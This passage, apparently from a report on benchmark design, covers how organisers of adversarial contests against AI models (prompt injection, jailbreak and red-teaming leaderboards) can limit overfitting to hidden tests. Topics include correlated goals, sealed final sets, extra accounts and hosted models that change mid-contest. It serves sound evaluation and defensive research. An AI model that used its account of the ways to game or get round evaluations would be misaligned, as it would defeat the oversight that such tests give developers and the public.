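Publishing the result on every goal for just one submission would raise the bound to 59 points. The protocol's board usually shows only that a submission fell short, and its guarantee lies between those in the first two rows. Allouah and Duchi give another reason to publish one overall score. When users can weigh several criteria differently, an entry has many more ways to become the best.

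### Related goals count for less

All these figures depend on the number of independent goals, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in a spreadsheet. If 1,000 goals are really 200 requests in five paraphrases each, and an attack always has the same result on all five, they contain no more information than 200 goals. Survey statisticians handle intermediate cases by dividing the number of items by

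1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 goals are worth about 333, and the half-width for 20 finalists rises from 5.8 to roughly 10 points. Treating each group as a single item gives 12.9 points, which is safe whatever the correlation.

The same problem affects contests with many attempts. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced plenty of data about its own scenarios, but for a claim about new scenarios, the sample size is only 41, the number of scenarios. Testing more models doesn't help much either. Running 1,000 goals on ten models produces 10,000 results, but each goal appears ten times, and models from the same developer often share weaknesses. A claim about future models would need a varied sample of models, and even then future models may differ from today's.

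Organisers can use this to save money by randomly assigning each goal to one of the four hidden targets, instead of running it on all four, and keeping the assignments the same for every entrant. A submission then needs up to 20,000 attempts instead of 80,000, while the number of independent goals stays at 1,000. For 200 submissions, that is up to 4 million attempts, and the two final runs for the 20 finalists would add up to 800,000 more. The finalists would also nominate up to 40,000 responses, which would take more than 1,300 hours to judge at two minutes each. Many organisers would therefore have to use fewer finalists or have people check only a random sample.

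### Which parts have been tried?

Organisers have used most of these rules on adversarial benchmarks. The main exception is the Ladder-style leaderboard, for which the evidence comes from proofs, simulations and ordinary machine learning contests.

| Rule | Use in adversarial testing | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed final set | NeurIPS contests of 2017 and 2018; hidden scenarios in Security Arena | Private scores on Kaggle |
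| Limit on scored attempts | NeurIPS 2018; SaTML 2024 | |
| Worst result over several attacks, with rescoring | NeurIPS 2018; RobustBench | |
| Attacks commissioned for each defence | Study of 12 published defences by Nasr and colleagues | |
| Showing only clear improvements | None of the contests described here | Proofs, a simulated attack and a rescored Kaggle contest |
| Publishing the gap for each finalist | None of the contests described here | Studies of Kaggle's public and private scores |

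These contests show that organisers can apply the rules in practice, but not how much overfitting each rule prevents, because none of them compared results with and without a particular rule.

### Does limited feedback make defences look too strong?

Attackers who know less usually do worse, so a rule that limits what they know can make a defence look stronger than it is. The organisers of the 2017 contest included the defence from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) as a baseline. It came first of 70 in the first development round, scoring 95.3%. Its designers then released the model, so attackers could study it directly. In the final, according to Kurakin and colleagues, it scored 77.3% on average and 1.9% under its worst attack. The release may not explain the whole drop, because attackers had also had two more months to improve and the final used different images.

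On a leaderboard that ranks defences, the organisers can avoid this problem by limiting only the feedback that the defences' designers receive. The attackers are not competing for a place on that leaderboard, so they can see the defence's code, every response and every verdict.

An entrant whose method fails on an attack board's hidden targets won't learn why, and may abandon a good idea that needed a small correction. Requiring code also excludes people who attack by hand, although in the study by Nasr and colleagues, human red-teamers found breaks that automated searches missed. The restricted board is for comparing methods, so organisers who mainly want to discover weaknesses should instead run an open contest with full feedback and pay for confirmed breaks.

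### Can developers repair what they cannot see?

Hidden tests also make it harder for developers to fix their models and for other researchers to check the results. Truong, Wang and colleagues propose, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, keeping a benchmark's questions private while publishing what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They give the SAT, a US college admission test, as an example to follow. Their main worry about private leaderboards such as SEAL is trust, since a company that runs a benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks.

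Gray Swan's second contest used a similar compromise. Dziemian and colleagues published the evaluation software but withheld nearly all the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. Sharing attacks helps developers repair their models, but once a developer has trained on them, a better score on those attacks is weak evidence of robustness to new ones. Organisers can reduce this conflict by sharing only attacks from retired sets.

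To help others replicate the results, the organisers could publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed set of goals before the contest. The hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about the goals but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Once the goals are public, outsiders can confirm that they are unchanged and rerun the open-weight targets.

Testing a hosted model also leaks the prompts, because the developer's servers receive every one. Google announced a possible remedy in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment, where the evaluators can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the prompts. This protects the prompts, but entrants can still overfit to the scores if the organisers return too many.

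### What about extra accounts?

An entrant can get around any limit on feedback by opening extra accounts. Contest platforms such as AIcrowd limit each participant to one account, but they can enforce this only as well as they can check identities. Separate teams can also share their scores without breaking this rule.

The sealed final limits the damage. Its 5.8-point margin depends on the number of finalists, so an entrant who overfits the hidden goals with a thousand submissions gains no advantage on the sealed ones. Someone with extra accounts could still take several places in the final, which would give them several chances of a lucky score and push out honest teams. Organisers should therefore verify finalists' identities and compare their code, which is much easier for 20 teams than for everyone who signs up.

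### What if a target changes during the contest?

A developer may update a hosted model without notice, or the organisers may add a model late. In Gray Swan's first contest, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 after the start, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate. By then, participants had had time to practise on other models and learn which attacks worked. The organisers also introduced the contest's goals in four weekly waves, so participants had more experience when they attempted the later goals.

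Organisers can freeze open-weight models by keeping a copy. For hosted models, they need a fixed version and a promise from the developer to keep it available. They can check that promise by running the same few reference attacks every week. If the attacks succeed on 60% of goals in the first week and 45% in the fifth, with no change to the attacks, judge or settings, the target or its safeguards have probably changed. The organisers should then rerun every current entry on the new version or remove that target from everyone's score. In the final, they should run all entries over the same few days, in random order, so that a late change affects them about equally.
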